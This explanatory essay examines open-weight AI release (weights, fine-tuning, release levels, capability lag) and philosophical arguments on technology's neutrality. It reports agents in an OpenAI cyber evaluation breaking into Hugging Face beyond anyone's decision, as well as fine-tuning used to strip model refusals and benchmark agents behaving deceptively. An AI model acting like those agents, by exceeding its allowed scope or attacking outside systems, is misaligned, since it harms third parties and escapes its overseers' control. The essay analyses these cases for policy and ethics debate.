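# Are openly released general-purpose AI models neutral, and should their release be restricted?

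## What it means to open a general-purpose AI model to the public

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not foresee. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A language model that corrects grammar and translates can also write phishing emails and spam. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that people are still discovering new uses and misuses for such systems. The developer has to decide who else may use the model. It can keep the model in-house, offer it through a website, publish it for anyone to download and run, or choose one of several arrangements in between. Developers, researchers and governments have argued over that choice since 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

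### Weights and fine-tuning

A developer that publishes a model mainly publishes its weights, a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts a vast quantity of text well. To answer a request, the model turns it into numbers, combines them with the weights layer after layer, and produces the answer piece by piece. Anyone who has the weights and some fairly standard software has the model.

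OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights, stored at a little over four bits each in a file of 60.8 gibibytes. Training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, and anyone can now download the result for free.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own reports, while someone with bad intentions might train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory for the largest models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, at 3.25 terabytes.

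One shortcut, however, is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model runs on W + BA, and the fine-tuner trains only B and A. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, it holds 100 million numbers. If B is 10,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 10,000, the fine-tuner adjusts only 160,000. Such shortcuts can reduce performance somewhat, but they let people alter a model that they could never have trained themselves.

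Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model (one the public can use only through a service, if at all) without giving them the weights. Solaiman and colleagues point out that this too can override safeguards, sometimes without the customer meaning it to. But the company still runs the altered model on its own machines and can switch it off.

### The range of release

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, sorted the release practices of 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

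| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Successively larger versions or wider access, with time in between to study the effects | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app for typing requests and reading answers | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
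| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Staged release doesn't quite fit this list, since it is a schedule and the other five are kinds of access. A developer also separately chooses whether to admit everybody or only approved users, and some now vet users of their strongest closed models. Limiting access to approved users works reasonably well for a hosted service, because the developer can revoke an account, but less well for a download, because any approved user can pass the file on. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned in 2022 to host its model first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version appeared.

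The steps along the gradient are uneven in how much control they leave the developer after release, though they may be fairly even for research or auditing. At the hosted and API levels, the developer can watch requests, cap their rate, block a user or replace the model. At the next level, where the model can be downloaded, the developer can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. Most of the dispute over openness concerns the step from API access to downloadable models.

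### Open-weight is not open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the training data and code are public. Open source is a stricter standard, which in ordinary software requires giving people the materials to study, change and rebuild the program, and the freedom to use and share it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, observes that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it. In November 2026, The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) still found no single accepted definition of an open model.

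Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, shows how quickly labels for open models become imprecise. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, called it open-source and described its licence as a modified version of MIT, a standard permissive software licence. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found that the licence no longer carries the MIT name. A company that sells access to models and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot itself calls the model "open weight", and Willison credits the company for using that term.

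For questions about misuse, access to a model's weights matters more than what the release is called, because a person needs the weights to repurpose the model. Licence terms do little to stop someone who already has them. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

### Breadth of access and retained control

People tend to mix up two quantities when they call a model "open". Breadth of access is how many people can use the model in practice, and retained control is the developer's power to monitor, change or withdraw it after release. Broader access does not always mean less control. ChatGPT, for example, has at least hundreds of millions of weekly users, and OpenAI can still change the model behind it overnight or withdraw it.

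*Beyond Release* calls a model *available* once its developer has released it, and *accessible* to the extent that people have what they need to use it. A very large open-weight model can be available without being very accessible. Solaiman and colleagues break access into three parts.

- **Resourcing** is the hardware and the money.
- **Technical usability** covers interfaces, tools and the skill a user needs.
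- **Utility** is whether the model does anything for that user, for instance whether it works in the user's language.

Running an openly released model on one's own machines can be expensive. In early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight H100 chips, or twelve for its longest inputs at full precision. Those chips cost $200,000 to $300,000, not counting servers. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, needed eight of the larger H200 chips, which cost about $256,000.

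Kimi K3 is even larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, and the file is 1.56 terabytes. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20 percent more memory than its weights occupy. At that rate, K3 would need about 24 H100s, which would cost roughly $600,000 at the prices they give. This estimate is rough, and renting chips avoids the purchase, but few individuals will run K3 at home.

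People who cannot run K3 themselves can still use it through a company that hosts it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were published, other companies could serve the model too. Willison counted seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. Publication widened access through these hosts, which keep some control because each can monitor and block its own customers. A user who objects can switch hosts or, with enough money, rent machines and run the model alone.

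Smaller models need less hardware. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop can provide.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, whatever the model's size. Özcan and colleagues write that these models "come with no undo button". OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune its own release, gpt-oss, to get round its refusals, and that the company would have no way to add safeguards or "to revoke access". A developer can ask Hugging Face to take a model down, which reduces its reach, but people who already have copies keep them.

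Some users want the permanence that worries critics of open release. A hosted model's behavior may change without warning, while someone with the weights can keep using the same version for as long as the hardware lasts and can keep sensitive data on the premises. It would be hard to address the critics' concern without also taking away the stability these users want.

### Release decisions since 2019

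OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, studying possible harms with outside partners between the stages. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by present standards. Researchers disagreed about whether this caution made sense, but according to Solaiman's timeline, limited access became more common for language models from then on, particularly for large ones from large companies. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through an API.

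Organisations founded on the principle of openness, by contrast, published large models. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, published GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, in February 2022. BigScience, a collaboration of over a thousand researchers, followed with BLOOM later that year. Both were unusually large for open models, since Solaiman found that most language models near the open end had fewer than six billion weights.

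Meta brought a large company's resources to open weights, though it restricted access at first. In February 2023 it offered the original LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for public download under its own licence, and Llama 3.1 405B followed in 2024. Meta has not kept to one policy, however. A table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API.

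OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber harm, as an attacker might. It concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below the level its internal rules call "High", and that existing open models already scored nearly as well on most of the biological tests. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026.

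DeepSeek, whose releases had done much to make open weights competitive, then announced conditions for its own future ones. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes a policy of 3 December 2026 that assesses publication of weights separately from web and API service, because the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers do not travel with the file. Every model the company means to publish must go through testing without them. The policy then sorts models into three tiers for each area of risk:

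- A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can go out after the usual assessment.
- One that matches or beats the best open model, but not the closed frontier, needs extra analysis and a committee's approval.
- One that reaches the frontier also needs that approval, and DeepSeek will publish it only if testing shows an ample margin of safety.

Under a rule like this, the distance between open and closed models helps to decide what a developer may publish.

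### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that distance with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The lag is the time between the best closed models reaching a given score and an open-weight model doing so. On 29 May 2026, Epoch estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* page had no newer general estimate by late November. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was around three months, so the gap had widened slightly.

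For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, three days after K2.6. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so the gap between any two models is less reliable than the average.

The four-month estimate may be too low. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train towards, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be seven or eight months. In October 2026, Epoch separately estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. But the four-month estimate predates Kimi K3, which may have narrowed the gap. Moonshot reports that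 K3 scores close to the leading closed models on many tests, though Moonshot ran many of those tests itself.

Whether the lag is four months or eight, a model that anyone can download and nobody can withdraw will probably match today's best closed models within a year. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, which extends access to people who could never afford to run K3.

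According to an old and common view, technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and the people who use it deserve the credit or blame for its effects. Is a general-purpose model neutral in this sense once the public can use it? If not, what does that imply for its release? The answer may differ between a model offered as a service to a vast audience and one released as a file that nobody can recall.

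## The view that a general-purpose model is neutral

Most people who call technology neutral treat the point as too obvious to need an argument. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which people can use to build a house or to crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry observed that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023) cites both remarks in *Technology and Neutrality* and notes that explicit defences of the neutrality thesis are hard to find. Philosophers have nevertheless developed two serious versions of it, one about what an artefact contains and the other about who is to blame for its effects.

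### Pitt's argument that artefacts contain no values

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of technology, published one of the few explicit defences in 2014. Heyndels lays it out like this:

1. If a technological artefact embodied moral values, we could identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. We cannot identify moral values empirically from an artefact.
3. So artefacts do not, and cannot, embody moral values.

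An artefact is anything people make on purpose to do something, such as a bridge, a hammer or a file of model weights. Pitt defines a value as someone's action-motivating endorsement of a preferred state of affairs. A gun contains steel and springs but no endorsements. Pitt can accept that the gunmaker had aims, because in his view those aims belong to the gunmaker. He also thinks that even if artefacts could embody values, it would be so hard to identify those values that saying so would be trivial or insignificant.

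The argument applies naturally to a language model. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a file of numbers, and nobody can point to a value judgment among them. But unlike a hammer, the model refuses some requests, and researchers can measure how often. Pitt could reply that the refusals are evidence of what OpenAI valued, just as a speed bump is evidence of what the local council valued. Someone else can fine-tune the refusals away, and the new version will reflect what that person wanted.

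The second premise is the weak one. If a value is a person's endorsement, no object could contain one, and we would know this without examining any. The philosopher Boaz Miller objects that Pitt's definition guarantees his conclusion, and Heyndels argues that we can identify an artefact's functions empirically and use them to identify its values.

Even if Pitt is right, his conclusion concerns only what is inside the artefact. A bottle of poison contains no malice, but it is still dangerous to leave one in a playground. Anyone deciding whether to release a model likewise needs to know about its effects.

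### Morrow's version: vice or ignorance

David Morrow, a philosopher who rejects the neutrality thesis, formulated it precisely before attacking it. In his version, inventing a technology T can have bad consequences, on balance, only if at least one of these holds:

- People have vicious T-relevant preferences.
- Users with minimally decent T-relevant preferences act out of ignorance.

A parallel part of the thesis is that T can do good, on balance, only if people have minimally decent preferences or if users with vicious preferences act out of ignorance.

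A preference is T-relevant if it affects whether or how a person uses T. When it is raining, a preference for staying dry is relevant to umbrellas, but a preference for pizza over pastries is not. A preference is vicious if we may condemn someone merely for having it, like a preference for seeing an innocent person hurt. Every other preference is minimally decent. This standard is low enough to include ordinary failings, such as impatience or an unwillingness to keep making large sacrifices for strangers, as well as the wish to see one's children succeed. "On balance" refers to the net effect, so a technology that does more good than harm does not have bad consequences on balance.

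The ignorance clause covers cases like thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects. The people who made and took it may have had decent preferences, but they didn't know what it would do. Morrow's opposite example is a man who shoots a stranger for the thrill of it, not knowing that the stranger was about to bomb a market.

The argument for the thesis goes through every possible case. An invention affects the world only when somebody uses it, or when others react to the prospect of its use. The user intends some effect that is either good or bad on balance, and either knows which it is or doesn't.

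| | The user knew | The user did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Good effect** | Credit the user's decent preferences | Put it down to the user's ignorance |
| **Bad effect** | Blame the user's vicious preferences | Put it down to the user's ignorance |

No cell in the table depends on any feature of T, so the argument should apply equally well to umbrellas and chatbots. It also applies to the Nazi gas chambers, which Morrow points out might count as neutral on this formulation, since nobody would have built them without vicious preferences. A technology can be neutral in his sense even if it does far more harm than good and everyone could have foreseen this. This version of the thesis therefore gives very little of the reassurance that people usually intend when they call AI models neutral.

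Misuse of language models mostly fits the table. A fraudster who has a model write phishing emails knows the effect and wants it, while a patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice does not know the effect. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and passes it on will fall into one column or the other, as will everyone who uses the modified version.

However, the ignorance column supports the thesis less than it seems to, because a harm can result from a user's ignorance without being the user's fault. The patients who took thalidomide didn't know its dangers, but we would still ask who could have found out. Similarly, a chatbot user can't inspect billions of weights to learn which answers are false. The developer may not know either, but is much better able to test the model.

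Another weak step is the inference that a user who knew the effect was bad must have had vicious preferences. People can knowingly contribute to a bad result for ordinary reasons, and Morrow's own counter-examples, such as overfishing, depend on this fact.

Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, models the assumption that technology acts only through its users. Each possible situation is a point, and actions are links from one situation to another. A technology adds or removes links. A tunnel, for example, adds a direct route from A to B. In this model, the route has no value in itself, and people reveal their values when they choose to take it. Iba worries that attributing values to technologies treats tools as if they were people, and so lets the actual people escape responsibility.

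But Iba also allows that sufficiently advanced AI systems might make value judgments, in which case he would have to revisit his argument. This concession is more pressing now than it was in 2014. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face the month before. About 700 agents joined the attack, and OpenAI worked out only afterwards that they were probably responsible. A defender of neutrality can still attribute the attack to ignorance, since OpenAI was the user and did not know what its agents were doing. That defence preserves the thesis but weakens the comparison with a hammer, which was attractive because the person holding the hammer decides where it lands. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided what the agents would attack.

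### Why release needs its own argument

The slogan "technology is neutral" runs together three claims:

1. The artefact contains no values.
2. Every bad effect, on balance, traces to a user's vice or ignorance.
3. The act of releasing the artefact is morally neutral.

Pitt argues for the claim about contents, and Morrow's formulation expresses the claim about effects. A developer who wants to be excused needs the claim about release. Marc Raibert, founder of the robotics company Boston Dynamics, once said he didn't think "the robots by themselves are scary". Ware, in *A Tech Blame Game*, takes him to mean that creating a technology is neutral and only its applications can be good or bad. She finds this naive or wilfully ignorant because the dangerous applications are so easy to foresee.

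The other two claims do not imply that releasing a model is neutral. Suppose Ben is shouting that he will stab his neighbour, and he asks Anna for a knife. She hands him one, and he stabs the neighbour. The knife contains no values, and the stabbing traces entirely to Ben's vicious preferences. Anna has still done something terrible, and she is to blame for it even though Ben is fully to blame for the stabbing.

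The natural reply is that a developer isn't much like Anna, since it offers its model to the public at large and has no idea which users mean harm. A better comparison might be a kitchen shop that sells thousands of knives and could guess that one of them will end up in a stabbing. Most of us think the shop does nothing wrong. Our reasons are roughly these:

- People need knives.
- One knife can do only so much damage.
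- An attacker could easily get a knife elsewhere.
- The shop can turn Ben away if he comes in shouting.

Neutrality is not on this list, and the verdict can change even when neutrality does not. A shop that sold dynamite over the counter on the same terms would be acting wrongly, even though dynamite contains no more values than a bread knife.

The last reason on the list can apply to a hosted model but not to published weights. A company that runs its own model can refuse Ben if his requests give him away, whereas a developer that publishes weights makes them available to him along with everyone else. The publisher therefore has one fewer reason to offer than the shop, but this doesn't show that publishing weights is wrong, because the other reasons may still hold.

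*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies a standard of this kind to companies whose civilian AI systems are likely to be used in armed conflict. The article holds them responsible for reasonably foreseeable outcomes, of which it identifies four, whether or not they intended them. It also proposes three linked, technically feasible actions that can reduce or even eliminate a developer's responsibility. A developer that does enough can therefore supply a dual-use system and be blameless. The article acknowledges that putting these actions into practice will take further research, so it is still unclear how much is enough.

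Someone can also consistently think that a model is not neutral and that its developer should release it. Morrow stresses that someone who rejects neutrality need not favour controls on inventors. The effects of a technology are very hard to predict, and penalties for predicting them wrongly might deter people from inventing anything.

### Does generality help?

Critics of neutrality often use examples whose narrow purpose is visible in the design, such as park benches with spikes to stop homeless people from lying down. Pitt's thesis covers every artefact, so a single spiked bench would be enough to refute it. But the bench would provide almost no evidence about language models, which have so many uses that no single purpose is visible in their design. Somebody could therefore give up the thesis for benches and keep it for general-purpose models, which is probably the most defensible position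 for a believer in neutrality.

Generality also seems to support the claim about release, because it limits what a developer can foresee. A regulator can examine how a system built to screen job applicants does that task, but nobody has a complete list of what people will do with a general-purpose model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers designed many of their regulatory tools for task-specific AI, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools no longer hold for general-purpose systems. This is a real difficulty for regulators, but harms that are hard to predict can be just as serious.

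The computer scientist Ed Felten coined the phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the hope of a machine that does everything except bad things. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) extends his point to generative AI. A toaster can't help design a bioweapon because it can do little besides make toast. But there is no simple or reliable way, short of crippling it, to stop a personal computer from ever helping someone violate privacy or design a dangerous molecule.

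Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argues that a model's creator cannot guarantee it will be used harmlessly, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. In his view, if the law made creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. He concludes that the law should instead regulate high-risk applications, in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

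Howard is right that no developer can guarantee harmless use. But few people would demand that guarantee from the maker of any product, and a developer who can't block every harmful use may still be able to block many. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* itself accepts that people can partly constrain a general-purpose system in various ways, though it denies that any one method will work in every context.

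In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder ask why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. It wouldn't help Anna to point out that her knife also slices bread. Grimmelmann and Widder find the appeal to generality intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection. They identify six factors that explain when it persuades, and use them to analyse generative AI. If the force of the appeal varies with the circumstances, then "it's general-purpose" cannot be a complete defence. The supplier has to explain why the excuse is a good one for this technology and this way of supplying it.

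Grimmelmann, in *The Laboratorium (3d ser.)*, summarises an essay on copyright in which he and A. Feder Cooper argue that a generative model differs from a video recorder, which tapes a cookery programme as readily as a feature film. The model is better at producing some outputs than others, and choices about training data and method affect what it memorises. Their concern is copied text, but the point plausibly applies to skills too. A developer that trains heavily on computer code will get a model that is good at code, and some of that skill will be useful for attacks. So it is too quick to say that the model is "aimed at nothing", because the developer has a lot of influence over what it is good at, even though the developer doesn't choose what people will do with it.

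Developers also find it harder to plead ignorance now that they test their models for dangerous uses. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it, and DeepSeek's new policy requires testing too. A company with such results can't plausibly claim that misuse in the areas it tested was unforeseeable. It can say that it judged the risk acceptable. This is a much better defence, but it concedes that releasing a model involves a judgment about consequences.

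Perhaps people who call general-purpose models neutral mean only that the good and bad uses cancel out. Heyndels describes a similar, weak version of the neutrality thesis, in which artefacts embody values that conflict and offset one another. He doubts that we can make sense of adding up values this way. Even if we can, a model's generality gives us no reason to expect the sum to be zero. A model with a thousand good uses and a thousand bad ones might be a great benefit or a disaster, depending on how often people pursue each use and how much is at stake.

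### The view in use

A deepfake is an AI-made image or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. In interviews for *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues asked people who worked on an open-source deepfake project about the ethics of what they were building. The software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke sorts the interviewees' justifications into four arguments, which she labels Freedom Zero, Open, Tech is Just a Hammer, and Inevitability.

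Only the hammer argument is a version of the neutrality thesis. Freedom Zero, the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose, is a claim about users' rights. A person could accept it and still think that a particular program does great harm. The inevitability argument, that somebody else would have built the tool anyway, is about how much difference one developer makes, and nobody would need to raise it about a harmless tool.

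The Open argument is presumably about control. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) explains that free and open-source licences remove a developer's ability to control what others do with the code, which is more or less their purpose. But the developer chose the licence, so the loss of control is no excuse, just as Anna can't excuse herself by saying that she no longer controlled the knife once Ben had it.

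A deepfake tool is also much narrower than a language model, so if its developers compare it to a hammer, the comparison can't appeal to them because of generality. People seem to make this comparison whenever somebody else performs the last step.

In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*, Widder distinguishes harms that come from how people implement a system from those that come from how others use it. Openness lets outsiders read the code and scrutinize the implementation more closely, but it weakens accountability for use. Developers of an open project might therefore be very careful about defects in their software while regarding misuse as somebody else's problem.

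According to a summary of the study in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), the open-source community knows about the ethical problems, but strict rules can lead to uncontrolled copies of a project, which makes it harder to govern. If a project bans a use, people who want that use can copy the code and carry on without the ban. This is a better reason to hesitate over restrictions than the hammer analogy, because it makes a claim about what restrictions would achieve, which evidence could support or refute.

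In the second half of 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that policy should be neutral between open and closed models. It wrote in its statement on open models that neither kind is "inherently better or worse". Some users want accessibility and flexibility, while others want the ease of use or trust that may come with an established closed model. Cato thinks the greater risk at present is that the government will harm innovation and liberty by restricting how the American AI industry develops.

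This claim compares two ways of releasing a model. It could be true even if both were dangerous, so it is not the neutrality thesis, though it sounds similar. Cato also argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. A strict believer in neutrality couldn't credit the models with these effects, because Morrow's formulation applies equally to harms and benefits. If the harms of an open model are attributed to its users, the benefits must be too.

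Cato accepts that cybersecurity and the use of Chinese models in certain infrastructure are valid topics for discussion, but it objects to treating them as problems with openness in general. Its position is therefore a judgment that the benefits of open models outweigh whatever risk they add. That judgment may well be correct, but it depends on how large the added risk is, which Cato does not estimate in its statement.

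## The view that wide access makes a model non-neutral

Philosophers who reject the neutrality thesis usually argue that an artefact can embody values because of how people made it or what it is for. Morrow argues instead that an invention changes how people behave by making some acts easier, even though people want the same things as before. If artefacts can embody values, a model might be non-neutral before anyone used it. Morrow's argument bears more directly on release because it applies only when people use the model, and usually only when many do.

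### Values in the material

Pitt challenged his critics to point to the values in a bridge. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, begins his answer by replacing Pitt's definition. For Miller, a value is anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, whether or not it moves anybody to act. He then gives a condition that is enough for an artefact to embody a value:

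1. The artefact has a value-laden function.
2. It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
3. Those features have no other reasonable justification.

High bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down. If the bars had no other reasonable purpose, the bench would embody hostility to homeless people. A council could reply that the bars help elderly people stand up, so a lot depends on what counts as another reasonable purpose.

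Miller answers Pitt's charge that any such values would be trivial by pointing out that artefacts last. The New York subway could have been built to be accessible to disabled people, but rebuilding it now is practically impossible, so today's passengers have to live with its builders' priorities.

An open-weight model is even harder to get rid of than a subway, but unlike with a subway, people can fine-tune it, so the values in it may not last.

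Surprisingly, Miller's condition also implies that the values we can most confidently find in a language model are the protective ones. Nearly all of a model's skills have respectable uses. The ability to write persuasively, for example, is useful to charities as well as fraudsters, so it fails the third clause. But training a model to refuse to help with nerve agents has little justification apart from protecting people.

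Miller thinks that embodied evil is a stronger reason against building something than expected misuse is. We condemn a death camp without weighing its harms against its benefits, but we can't condemn a general-purpose model that way. Someone who objects to releasing one has to weigh its expected misuse against its expected benefits.

Heyndels agrees that artefacts can embody values but rejects most of Miller's reasons. Miller imagines a blind woman who loves archery but can't recognise a good archer, and infers that a value can be present without being identifiable. Heyndels replies that she might recognise a good archer from how they talk, and that Pitt never required *everybody* to be able to identify the value. Miller also argues that a road sign embodies safety partly through its material, because an unreadable or distracting sign wouldn't keep anyone safe. Heyndels responds that someone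 who believes in neutrality can agree that a warning needs suitable paint and metal, yet still hold that these materials are neutral with regard to safety.

### Values in functions

Heyndels argues that the real mistake is to treat an artefact as only a physical object. Physics can be used to describe a hammer's mass and shape, but we can't judge that it is a bad hammer without knowing what hammers are for. A full description of an artefact therefore includes its functions, which researchers can find out by ordinary methods. Historians look for evidence of what a planner intended, and sociologists study what an object does for a group whose members may never have thought about it.

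In this account, a function can explain why an artefact came to exist or continues to exist, or it can be what the artefact contributes to a larger system. Both kinds can be intended or unintended.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Explains why the artefact exists** | A sea dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity |
| **Contributes to a larger system** | A spiked bench helps to keep homeless people out of public places | A camera that fails to track black faces adds to social inequality |

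Intentions are open to moral judgment. If the makers of an artefact intended something bad and most people use it that way, the artefact embodies a bad value. Users can also change the value an artefact embodies. Alfred Nobel probably didn't intend dynamite for killing people, but killing became one of the purposes that explain why dynamite still exists. And an artefact can go against a value without anyone intending it. The HP camera in the table followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, which was unfair whatever HP intended.

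A general-purpose model doesn't fit this account very well. Its originally intended function is something like "help with whatever people ask", which is too broad to have much moral significance. Heyndels's test for its uses is whether most of them are praiseworthy or blameworthy. For a popular chatbot, emails and homework would far outnumber other uses. A model that helped write a million essays and cause one epidemic would pass this test, so counting uses is the wrong way to decide whether to release a model.

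Counting contributions to larger systems has the opposite problem, because nearly everything contributes to one. Heyndels admits that even the water bottle on someone's desk contributes to the global economy. A language model contributes to both fraud and fraud detection, so it would presumably embody both good and bad values. He doubts that we can add values up, so we can't use his account to judge whether such a model is good or bad overall.

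The account works better for the narrower things people make from a model. If someone fine-tunes an open-weight model to write scam messages and sells the result, the new version has an obvious function and moral character. The account can also cover particular defects, such as a model giving much worse medical advice in some languages than in others.

If use can change an artefact's functions, then releasing a model to the public can change the values it embodies, even if its weights stay the same. A model used as a research tool inside a company might acquire a function after release that nobody at the company intended.

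### Refusals that a user can remove

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) argues that AI is a stronger counterexample to Pitt's view than bridges are. Pitt connects values with ranking options and acting on the ranking. A bridge does neither, but an artificial agent, a system that pursues a goal through its own choices, does both. The paper's test for whether a technology embodies a value is whether its design alone gives us good reason to expect results that align with that value.

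On this view, an agent embodies honesty only if it contains a model that ranks options by how honest they are, and that model reliably guides its choices. Good behaviour isn't sufficient. For example, a cash machine gives honest balances, but only because its programmers made it display the right number, and it has no representation of honesty.

They cite as evidence the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues built from 134 text adventure games with labels for 13 categories of wrongdoing. One agent learned by trial and error to collect achievements in the games. A second version added an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored each available action for immorality and made the agent less likely to choose the worst ones. This version behaved better in ten categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. GPT-4, when instructed to behave morally, improved in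 every category except deception, where it did slightly worse.

These results are good evidence that designers can shift what an agent does, but weaker evidence about whether the model itself embodies the value. In the GPT-4 comparison, the weights were presumably the same both times, and the difference was a paragraph of instructions. If anything embodied the value, it was the model and that paragraph together, and a user could write a different paragraph.

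Trained-in refusals are a better candidate, because they are in the weights. A model whose training makes it likely to refuse harmful requests seems to pass the test. If a user then fine-tunes the refusals away, the user has made a new artefact without a value that the old one had. A believer in neutrality might say that the original model never had the value, because it was so easy to remove. This seems wrong, because cutting a car's brake lines doesn't show that the car never had brakes.

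However, the test concerns the likely results of use, and those depend on which version people run. Users of a hosted model run the developer's version, while users of an open-weight model can run any version. The people most eager to remove the model's refusals are also the ones the developer most wanted it to refuse. An open-weight model can therefore embody the avoidance of harm as most people use it and still prevent little of the harm.

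*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) offers a way to avoid the question of where values reside. It argues that new technologies make some outcomes more likely and others less likely, so no technology "of scale" is neutral in the sense of leaving those likelihoods unchanged. This is close to a truism, and it doesn't tell us whether the change is for the better. Morrow's argument is more ambitious, because he tries to show how an invention can lead decent people to a bad result.

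### How cheaper acts change behaviour

Morrow's model comes from ordinary microeconomics. An invention lowers the cost of achieving some goal, where "cost" includes time and emotional strain as well as money. If the goal was impossible before, we can treat its old cost as infinite. When the cost of an act falls relative to the alternatives, people tend to do it more, even though their preferences stay the same.

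His example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local production is worth 5, and each hour of travel lowers that value by 1. The round trip to New York takes six hours, so Broadway is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and she sees the local show. Then a high-speed train cuts the journey to one hour each way. Broadway is now worth 10 − 2 = 8, so she goes there instead. The train hasn't forced her to do anything or changed her taste in theatre.

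An invention can also affect people who never use it. Mechanical harvesters let large farms sell tomatoes more cheaply, which lowered the market price. A small farmer who still picked by hand then had to pick more tomatoes to earn the same amount.

Morrow's main cases against neutrality are collective action problems, in which each person does what is best for them and everyone ends up worse off. Overfishing is the standard example. Suppose a hundred boats share a fishery, and modern gear earns a boat an extra $5,000 a year. The fish population can sustain itself if no more than 20 boats have the gear. Beyond that, each additional boat with the gear costs every boat $100 a year.

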